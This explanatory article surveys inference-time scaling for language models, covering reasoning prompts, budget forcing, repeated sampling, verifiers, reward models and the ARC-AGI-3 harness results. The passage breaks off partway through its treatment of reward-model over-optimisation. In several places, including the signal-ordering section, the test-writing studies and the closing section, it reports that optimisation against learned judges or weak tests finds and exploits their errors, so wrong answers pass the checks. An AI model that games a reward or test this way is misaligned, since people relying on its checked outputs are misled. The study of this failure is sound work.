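# Where the guidance comes from when AI models improve with more inference-time computation: verifiers, reward models and self-direction

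## What does it mean to scale computation at inference time, and what counts as guidance?

Inference-time scaling, or test-time scaling, means giving a trained AI model more computation while it works on a problem so that it returns a better answer. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text. They acquire their abilities in training, when an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. Inference happens after training, when someone types in a question and the model responds. *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) covers only techniques that leave the weights unchanged, and counts ensembles, in which several models work on the same question, as an early example. The methods in Raschka's textbook chapter on the subject raised a base model's accuracy from about 15 per cent to around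 52 per cent.

Extra computation does not by itself separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model does the same sum a hundred times, it may produce ninety wrong totals and ten right ones, and something has to pick out a right one. An answer key could do this, or a second model trained to check sums. Choosing the most common total would also work, provided the wrong totals mostly differ from each other. All of these are guidance, meaning information that steers the extra computation towards better answers. Guidance can also come before the model answers, such as an instruction to work step by step. Whether a model that gets better this way is improving itself depends a good deal on where the guidance comes from.

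### A fixed model as a distribution over texts

A fixed model is one whose weights do not change during use. Mathematically it is a probability distribution over texts, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues put it in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026): every finite text has some probability of being the output, possibly zero, and the probabilities sum to one. The model builds a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the surrounding software draws one. Among the options is an end token, and when the draw lands on it the text is finished. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the probability of the whole output is

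$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, y)\,\prod_{n=1}^{t} p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

That is, multiply together the probabilities of the tokens, each given what came before it, and then multiply by the probability of stopping there.

Suppose that after the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" a model gives probability 0.6 to "56" and 0.3 to "54", and that after either number it gives 0.9 to the end token. The complete answers "56" and "54" then have probabilities 0.54 and 0.27. Asking again doesn't change these probabilities, because the distribution stays the same as long as the weights and the preceding text do. Extra computation can instead be used to draw more samples, change the text that precedes the next draw, or sort the outputs.

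*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that a model's next-token probabilities can sum to one at every step while the probabilities of all finite texts sum to less than one, because some of the probability goes to texts that never end. In practice the operator sets a maximum length, so generation stops anyway.

### Four ways to spend more computation on one problem

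*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) treats the model as a component of a larger program, which may call it once or thousands of times, and classifies these programs by structure.

The simplest structure is longer reasoning. The model writes an intermediate text *z*, its working, and then writes the answer *y* from both the question and the working. In the multiplication example, once the text contains "7 × 8 = 7 × 4 × 2 = 28 × 2", a competent model will give "56" a much higher probability than before. The guidance comes from whatever led the model to write useful working, such as a prompt or earlier training, since nothing selects among rival answers.

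Repeated sampling draws many complete answers to the same question. Best-of-N, the standard version, scores each of N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Majority voting uses no scores and keeps the most common final answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, known as coverage or pass@k, rises with k if the model has any chance of answering correctly. AlphaCode, a program-writing system that Welleck and colleagues describe, sampled up to a million programs for a problem, then filtered them by heuristics and by running them.

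Revision starts from one draft. The model receives feedback on the draft from some source of information, uses it to write a new version, and repeats the cycle until a stopping rule ends it. The feedback may come from the same model under a different prompt. Self-Refine, for example, uses one model with three prompts, for drafting, criticising and rewriting. Welleck and colleagues point out an advantage of revision over best-of-N. If a compiler reports an error on line 12, a reviser can change that line, whereas best-of-N can only use the report to prefer some other program.

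Search over partial solutions discards weak candidates before any answer is complete. The program keeps a set of partial solutions, has the model generate several possible next steps for each, scores the results and continues from the best ones. If it keeps 16 partial solutions and tries 64 continuations of each, it scores 1,024 candidate steps per round. For a ten-step problem, the model writes about as much text as it would for 1,024 full answers, but the search needs roughly 10,000 scores where best-of-N would need about 1,000. Errors in the scorer therefore have many more chances to harm the result.

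Much of the literature uses coarser categories. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) calls reasoning and revision sequential scaling, and calls sampling followed by selection parallel scaling. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) adds a hybrid class for methods that combine the two, such as tree search.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar technique that falls outside the definition. A proposer model writes practice problems related to the one at hand, a solver model attempts them, and reinforcement learning updates the weights of both before the solver attempts the real problem. This uses extra computation at the time of use, but it is excluded because the weight updates turn the solver into a different model.

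### What can tell a good attempt from a bad one

A verifier is anything that scores, accepts or rejects a candidate answer, whether or not it is reliable. A spell-checker, for example, flags "recieve" but misses "their" where the writer meant "there".

An oracle is a verifier that is always right, usually because it has the correct answer. Researchers use oracles to find the most a method could gain. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that needs an oracle to work has little practical use, because the correct answer isn't available in real applications.

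A reward model is trained to predict how good an answer is. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. A process reward model scores each step, like a teacher marking every line of working. Outcome models are easier to train, according to Venktesh and colleagues, because labelling every step of a solution by hand takes a lot of work.

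A model-based judge is a language model prompted to evaluate answers, for example by choosing the better of two. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes such judges as a scalable alternative to human evaluation. They need no extra training, but Venktesh and colleagues report that off-the-shelf judges often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than models trained for the purpose.

An intrinsic signal is a score taken from the model itself, such as the probability it gave to its answer or the agreement among several of its answers. A person relies on agreement in the same way when they add up a restaurant bill three times and trust the total that came up twice.

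These categories overlap in some cases. *Prism* (2026) is a search method for language models that fill in text by a different procedure from the left-to-right one above. It prompts the same model to say whether its completed answer is correct, Yes or No, and the score is the probability of Yes when only those two replies are counted. This score counts as a judge's verdict, because the model is prompted to assess the answer, and also as an intrinsic signal, because it is computed from the same weights that generated the answer.

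A score can also look more informative than it is. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* plots a set of 180 candidate scores, 139 of which lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so a small scoring error could change which candidate wins.

### An ordering of signals by reliability

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, and ranked the signals those systems use from strongest to weakest:

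1. Formal checkers, such as proof checkers and type systems. They are sound by construction, so a proof that passes really does prove the formal statement.
2. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks. It is reliable but incomplete: a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.
3. Learned judges, which include reward models and prompted judges. Their own competence limits them, and a system that optimises against them can learn to exploit their mistakes.
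4. Intrinsic signals, which are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Proof checkers, however, can be used on few everyday questions, whereas a model can attach a confidence estimate to any answer.

According to Chen and colleagues, the strength of demonstrated improvement tracks this ordering. They call that "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law", and the caution seems right. The pattern comes from comparing different papers, and measuring it would require holding the model and task constant while changing only the signal. Tasks with proof checkers also have unusually clear standards of success, which makes improvement easier to demonstrate and perhaps easier to achieve. The corpus is also young, with 74 per cent of the papers dating from 2026. The ordering is still a sensible first guess about how far to trust a signal, but it doesn't cover whether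 the goal itself is worthwhile. A proof checker, for example, can't establish whether a theorem was worth proving.

Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound. Researchers who study inference-time scaling often use the word more broadly, to include checkers that can be wrong, and that usage better suits a discussion of weak guidance.

### Three meanings of "external"

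Information is external at run time if it reaches the model from outside its weights while the model is working on the problem. Examples include error messages, web pages and prompts. Information is external in origin if it traces back to people or to the world outside the model, even if the model learned it in training years earlier. Information is directly human-supplied if a person provided that particular item, for example by typing the instruction or marking the answer.

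Writers easily switch between these meanings. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction without any external or human feedback, a definition based on what happens at run time. But suppose engineers train a model further to repair its own mistakes, and it then does so unaided. Welleck and colleagues discuss such a model under intrinsic refinement, while noting that the training added new information. Kamoi and colleagues classify the same kind of training as external information. The two surveys differ here only in how they classify the model, since Welleck and colleagues go by what it receives as it runs and Kamoi and colleagues go by where its ability came from.

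Software testing shows how much the meanings can differ. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. In *CodeT* (2022), a language model writes many candidate solutions to a programming problem and also writes the tests. An interpreter, the program that executes code, runs the solutions against the tests, and the method picks a solution that agrees well with both the tests and the other solutions. This procedure is built into the harness, the surrounding program that supplies prompts, tools, memory, loops and stopping rules, so the model does not decide to do any of it. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) prints an example of the prompt from its own run of CodeT, which tells the model to write only test statements. That harness requests up to 500 tests per problem on one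 benchmark and groups solutions that pass exactly the same tests.

Suppose the task is to compute a median, and the model writes a test that expects 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Piece of information | Outside the weights at run time? | External in origin? | Directly from a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The instruction to write tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the harness's author |
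| The expected value, 2.5 | No, the model produced it | Yes, if the model learned about medians from human text | No |
| The verdict, pass or fail | Yes, the interpreter computed it | Yes | No |

The interpreter determines what the code returns, but the test's expected value comes from the model. If the model's code wrongly takes the lower of the two middle numbers and returns 2, the test's expected value may well be 2 too, and the interpreter will report a pass.

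Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, looked for this kind of matched error. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written, then had the models write tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14 per cent of the faults, against 25 per cent for tests written from the task description alone. Both rates are low partly because the study kept only faults that were hard to expose, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate. When prompted to question and correct its tests with the faulty code in view, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but still caught fewer faults. The researchers suspect that the tests' expected values are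 the cause, although they did not check those directly.

In the ordering above, a test run counts as execution feedback, one step below proof. But when the model writes the test's expected value, only the program's output counts as execution feedback, because the value it is compared with comes from the model.

### Questions to ask of any system

The word "external" is therefore too imprecise to describe a system's guidance. It helps to ask more specific questions, using CodeT as an example.

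- Who sets the task? In CodeT a person does, through the problem description.
- Who prompts the next step? The harness does, following a sequence that its author fixed in advance.
- Who scores the attempts? The interpreter runs them and a hand-written ranking rule combines the results. (Chen and colleagues' question of who validates an improvement belongs here.)
- What grounds the score? Partly the actual behaviour of the code, and partly the model's own expectation of the right output.
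- When did that information enter? The knowledge behind the expected values came in during training, the instructions came with the prompt, and the test results appeared only when the code ran.

If a programmer had written the tests beforehand, the harness could still sample the same solutions, call the same interpreter and count passes the same way. But the answers to the last two questions would change, and a pass would be evidence that the code does what the programmer wanted.

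## Why does a fixed model need a prompt or a surrounding program to use extra computation?

A fixed model stops when it generates an end token. Each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so the only way to use more computation on one answer is to have the model write more text first. If the model tends to reply "60" straight after the question, a faster computer only produces "60" sooner. A prompt has to make the model write out its working, or a surrounding program has to call it again after it stops. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length can do so without such a prompt because they learned to keep writing during training.

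### Reasoning prompts

The best-known prompt for this is "Let's think step by step". Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, placed it after each question and let the model write. They then called the model a second time with all of that text plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that followed. With a GPT-3 model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on the harder GSM8K.

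The wording mattered a great deal. When Kojima and colleagues tested sixteen phrases on MultiArith, accuracy was 77.3 per cent with "First," and 57.5 with "Let's think", but 15.5 with "Abrakadabra!" and 18.8 with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with no phrase. So extra words in the prompt don't improve accuracy by themselves, and the useful phrases are the ones that usually come before written working. Small models gained little, and accuracy on commonsense questions did not improve.

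The prompt "Let's think step by step" is the same for every problem, so it can't contain information about any particular answer. It could contain a little information about method, but worked examples contain more. With eight worked examples, the same model scored 93.0 per cent on MultiArith, but with examples borrowed from a commonsense quiz it scored only 27.0 per cent.

### Does the prompt add information, or select behaviour already present?

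Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested pretrained models without a reasoning prompt, giving them only "Q:", the question and "A:". The usual procedure, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Wang and Zhou's program instead took each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each, which produced ten different answers.

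One question asks for the total price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second glass costs 60 per cent of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large gave the wrong greedy answer, $60. Starting from its tenth-ranked opening, the model wrote "We can calculate", then multiplied and subtracted to reach the correct answer, $64.

The program still had to pick that answer out of the ten. It used the model's confidence in the tokens of the final answer:

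$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \big[p(\text{top token at } t) - p(\text{second token at } t)\big]$$

The confidence measure is the gap in probability between the two most probable options at each token of the answer, averaged over those tokens. The greedy answer, "$60", scored 0.029, and the reasoned answer, "$64", scored 0.994. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, choosing the path with the largest average gap gave 72 per cent accuracy, against 44 for greedy decoding and 37 for choosing the path with the highest overall probability. On the full test set, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent, close to the 67.8 per cent of a version with additional training on instructions and worked reasoning.

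For school arithmetic, then, the working was already among the model's likely outputs, and Wang and Zhou conclude that prompts mostly make the model give it as its first choice. But on artificial tasks that require tracking several changes in a row, correct working became rare once a task needed three or more steps. Their method raised accuracy from 70 to 94 per cent when the model had two coin flips to follow, but only from 48 to 55 per cent when it had four. On some of these harder tasks, worked examples in the prompt had what they call a "teaching" role, because the model copied a procedure it seldom produced unprompted.

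Whether reasoning is "already present" in a model is therefore a matter of degree. A model gives some probability to many correct proofs that it will never write in practice. A line of reasoning that appears in one of ten branches is usefully available, but one that would appear once in a billion samples isn't. A prompt that makes such rare reasoning likely has supplied outside help, even though the weights could always have produced the text. The decoding method also relied on outside help, because researchers chose to branch at the first token and worked out which kind of confidence to trust.

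### Forcing the model to continue

In a revision loop, the surrounding program has to start each new round because the model can't call itself again after it finishes. A bare instruction such as "review your answer" has often worked poorly on reasoning problems.

Budget forcing intervenes slightly earlier. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its working, then a marker that ends the thinking, then its answer. If the model produces the marker too early, the program suppresses it, appends "Wait" and lets the model continue. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rechecks the letters after "Wait" and finds three. The program can also insert the marker itself to cut the thinking short. Asking for a given length in the prompt worked badly because the model couldn't reliably count its own tokens.

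Before any of this, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. They collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out working and an answer for each, and kept 1,000 examples chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The results on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, separate the stages:

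| Setting | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 8 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0 | 15 |
| Marker suppressed twice, nothing appended | 50.0 | 15 |
| Marker suppressed twice, "Wait" appended | 53.3 | 16 |
| Best result with budget forcing | 56.7 | 17 |

Fine-tuning accounts for seven of the extra problems solved and forced continuation for two. The gains level off by the sixth time the model is kept from ending its reasoning, and doing this too often can send it into repetitive loops. A gain of two problems is also weak evidence. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two training sets whose AIME scores differed by one problem, their 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points.

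On larger tests, "Wait" seems mainly to prevent a loss of accuracy. Suppressing the marker twice and appending nothing lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 93.0 to 90.2 per cent. Appending "Wait" instead kept it at 93.0, the same as leaving the model alone. On 198 graduate-level science questions, "Wait" raised accuracy slightly, from 57.6 to 59.6 per cent, but "Hmm" and "Alternatively" raised it by the same amount.

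The effect of the fine-tuning is harder to explain. Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct by the project's own grading, which suggests that the examples taught the model a way of working more than they taught it correct answers. The choice of examples still mattered. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7 per cent on AIME, and training on 1,000 picked only for variety gave 26.7 per cent, no better than the original model. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that the model had already gained the ability in pretraining and that the examples activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same result as "revealing" a latent ability. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the original model already scored 84.0 on MATH500 and the result does not show what the examples would do for a weak model. Li, Zhao and colleagues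 (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, conclude more narrowly that small sets of this kind work only when the skill is already within the original model's reach.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added "Wait" to the output of the original Qwen model, without the fine-tuning. Doing this twice raised its AIME accuracy from 13.3 to 15.6 per cent. Wu used different prompts and sampling settings, so the change is more informative than the starting level. Wu also argues that most of the published s1 curve comes from cutting the model off at a length limit. Accuracy rises with the limit because fewer problems get a premature answer, and models with no special training show the same slope.

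Wu also found that a model given repeated "Wait"s may switch from a right answer to a wrong one and back. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered 9.11, then 9.8, then 9.11. s1 solved one of two AIME problems with one "Wait", but only the other with two. The word prompts the model to continue but carries no information about whether the current answer is right, so, as Wu points out, improvement isn't guaranteed unless an oracle determines when to stop.

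### Programs that rewrite the prompt

People wrote all of the prompts above. GEPA, a method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, hands that job to a program. It starts with a simple prompt, a set of training tasks and a metric that scores each output from 0 to 1, and repeats a cycle until it has used up its allowance of runs:

1. Pick an existing prompt from among those that do best on at least one task. This keeps alive a prompt that is mediocre on average but good at something.
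2. Run it on a small batch of tasks, and record the working, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
3. Show all this to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and test it on a separate validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. In one case, it started with a one-line instruction to produce a search query and ended with a page of instructions. One of them was to name the wider region in the query if the question is about that region and the first document covers a small parish. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6 per cent on average with up to 35 times fewer runs.

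GEPA still needs someone to supply a metric, μ, and whatever the evaluator needs to apply it, *m*, such as correct answers, a marking scheme or unit tests. Agrawal and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average of μ(*y*, *m*), where *y* is the output. If the metric rewards the wrong thing, the loop will find prompts that achieve it. Unlike "Let's think step by step", the resulting prompt contains lessons drawn from scored attempts at the task, so it passes information from the answer key to the model.

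ACE, the method in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), builds up a collection of short notes. One model plays three roles: it attempts a task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and turns the lessons into entries that ordinary code merges into the collection. Keeping the entries separate guards against a failure that Zhang and colleagues saw when a model rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. One step later the model had condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored without notes.

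On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, ACE improved accuracy by up to 17.1 per cent without correct answers to learn from. It used feedback from running the model's code in the simulated apps, which provided part of the guidance that correct answers would have given. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also automatically evolves the procedure that writes the notes, but that procedure still learns from attempts at training tasks.

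### Memory, tools and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness can greatly affect a model's performance without judging anything. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares how many actions the system takes with a human baseline. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

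Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6 per cent under the Provider Adapter harness, at about $17,000.

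OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the old harness also ran them in conditions they hadn't been trained for.

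Neither harness gives the model the rules of a game or identifies good moves. The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, and the games respond to its moves in the same way under both. The gap mostly measures how much Astra's score falls when it loses that reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, well above its maximum-effort score in the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The model matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction, though on a different set of games.

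Giving the model tools also changes what the score measures. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and ARC Prize saw it write maze solvers, planners and a program that checked its predictions against what happened next in the game. That last program is a verifier that the model built for itself, though the observations still came from the game.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, later said that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95 per cent with its software, against 30.16 per cent on the official measure. This is a vendor's report on its own product, and the two numbers are comparable only if both runs used the same games. If the result holds up, another company's model would show a gap as large as Astra's, with a harness that the model's developer didn't build.

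## How much do extra attempts gain with a perfect checker, an imperfect one and none?

The gain from repeated sampling depends on how the harness picks among the attempts, and in simple cases we can calculate it with a little arithmetic.

### Coverage and the value of an oracle

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is therefore

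$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.1, coverage is 65 per cent for ten attempts and 99.5 per cent for fifty. With an oracle, accuracy equals coverage, because the oracle finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. If the harness picks at random, accuracy stays at 10 per cent for any *k*, because a randomly chosen attempt is no more likely to be right than the first.

The formula applies to a single problem, and putting an average into it overstates the gain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Meta's small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27 per cent per try. If every problem had that success rate, ten tries would give 96 per cent coverage. The actual rates give 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model gives limited help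 because models tend to struggle with the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B across these problems have a correlation of 0.80.

Much of the interest in repeated sampling goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose from 0.02 per cent with one attempt to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. The headline result was on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. Repeated sampling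 could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent for about $11, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0 per cent for $39.

However, the 56 per cent is a coverage figure. The same unit tests both selected and graded the successful attempt, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as a success. For 11.3 per cent of the problems, the tests also gave different results when run repeatedly on the same code, although excluding those problems made little difference to the scores.

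On MATH, where no automatic checker was available, coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, with a reward model and with the two combined, but the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Majority voting can't use a rare correct answer, because one more correct answer in thousands doesn't change which answer is most common. A reward model could in principle have done better by recognising good working, but this one mostly failed to. Good working was there to detect, since over 90 per cent of the 105 solutions with correct answers that Brown and colleagues read on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, followed valid steps.

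### A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers

Most checkers fall somewhere between an oracle and a random pick. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability *t*, its true-positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability *f*, its false-positive rate. The harness keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. On each attempt, the probability of a correct answer that passes is *pt*, and the probability of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − *p*)*f*. Rejected attempts don't count, so the accuracy of the answer that finally passes is

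$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers (*t* = 0.9) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (*f* = 0.05). If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being correct (*p* = 0.1), 67 per cent of the accepted answers will be correct on average. If that chance is 1 per cent (*p* = 0.01), the share falls to 15 per cent. More attempts cannot raise this ceiling, because it does not depend on the number of attempts, *k*.

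If the harness gives up after *k* attempts, accuracy is a little lower, because sometimes nothing has passed by then. Iyengar shows that it equals the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, where *s* is the chance that any one attempt passes. For the same verifier, this gives:

| Attempts | Oracle, *p* = 0.1 | Imperfect verifier, *p* = 0.1 | Oracle, *p* = 0.01 | Imperfect verifier, *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
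| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 67% | 39% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 100% | 15% |

With few attempts, the imperfect verifier does nearly as well as the oracle, and the gap becomes large only as the number of attempts grows. A trial with few attempts can therefore make a verifier look better than it will be with many.

The same thing happens in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can come from healthy people even if the test is good. Here, correct answers are rare. To reach 90 per cent accuracy at *p* = 0.01, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. Rejecting correct answers does less harm. If *f* is zero, a low *t* only means that the harness needs more attempts, which is why proof checkers work so well with repeated sampling.

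Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran every passing program against a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

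Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often, as the formula implies when *p* is low. For some models the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it. Iyengar measured *f* and found that it is higher for stronger models, meaning that their wrong programs pass the tests more often. Their passing programs can still be wrong less often, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs.

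Stroebl and colleagues then set a penalty for wrong programs that pass the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to try at all. With a low penalty, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The tasks were short and people had written the tests; tests written by a model might well be worse.

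### Spending a fixed budget

Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between more attempts, a second model and more checking. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes the choice using a small pilot on problems with known answers. It estimates from the pilot how often each model succeeds and how often the verifier is wrong, then predicts the accuracy of each option. In tests on published data from seven benchmarks, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as asking more judges, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT reduces the need for outside guidance but doesn't remove it, because someone must already have the correct answers to the pilot problems.

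Asking more judges can make the accepted answers less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose each call to a judge accepts a correct answer with probability 0.8. A third of the wrong answers are plausible, and each call accepts one of those with probability 0.6 but never accepts the rest. A single call then accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A majority vote over very many calls accepts every correct answer, but also every plausible wrong one, or 33 per cent of all wrong answers. If half the attempts are correct, the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 80 to 75 per cent.

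In general, more calls lower the ceiling when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VStress*, show the same effect in a simulation with artificial errors. When each verdict was wrong 35 per cent of the time, independently of the others, taking the majority of five verdicts raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.66 to 0.77. The gain shrank to nothing as the errors became fully shared. When each verdict was wrong 65 per cent of the time, voting lowered accuracy. The result mostly confirms what probability theory predicts, and it can't show how often real verifiers share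 their errors.

### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so extra attempts on a problem can lower the chance of ending with a correct one. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, extra attempts may stop helping, but they don't lower that chance.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this by the upper tails of the scores. Best-of-N succeeds only if the best score among the correct answers beats the best score among the wrong ones. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of *n* scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln *n*). The mean matters most when *n* is small, but the spread matters more and more as *n* grows. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the wrong answers catch up at around

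$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where *c* stands for correct and *w* for wrong. Say the correct answers average one point higher and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 attempts. With a standard deviation of 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. A modest difference in spread can thus decide whether best-of-N is useful at any practical scale, although the formula gives only the rough size of the crossover and not the exact best number of attempts.

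Even when correct answers eventually get the top score as attempts increase, the failure rate falls more slowly than with an oracle. For bell-curve scores, it shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, whereas an oracle's shrinks exponentially. Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and stops before the wrong answers' top scores catch up. That assumption fails if the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

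### Over-optimising a learned reward

The standard measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers, ran best-of-n with the proxies, and then scored the winning answers with the gold model.

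To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as selection moves the distribution of outputs away from that of the original model. For best-of-n it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

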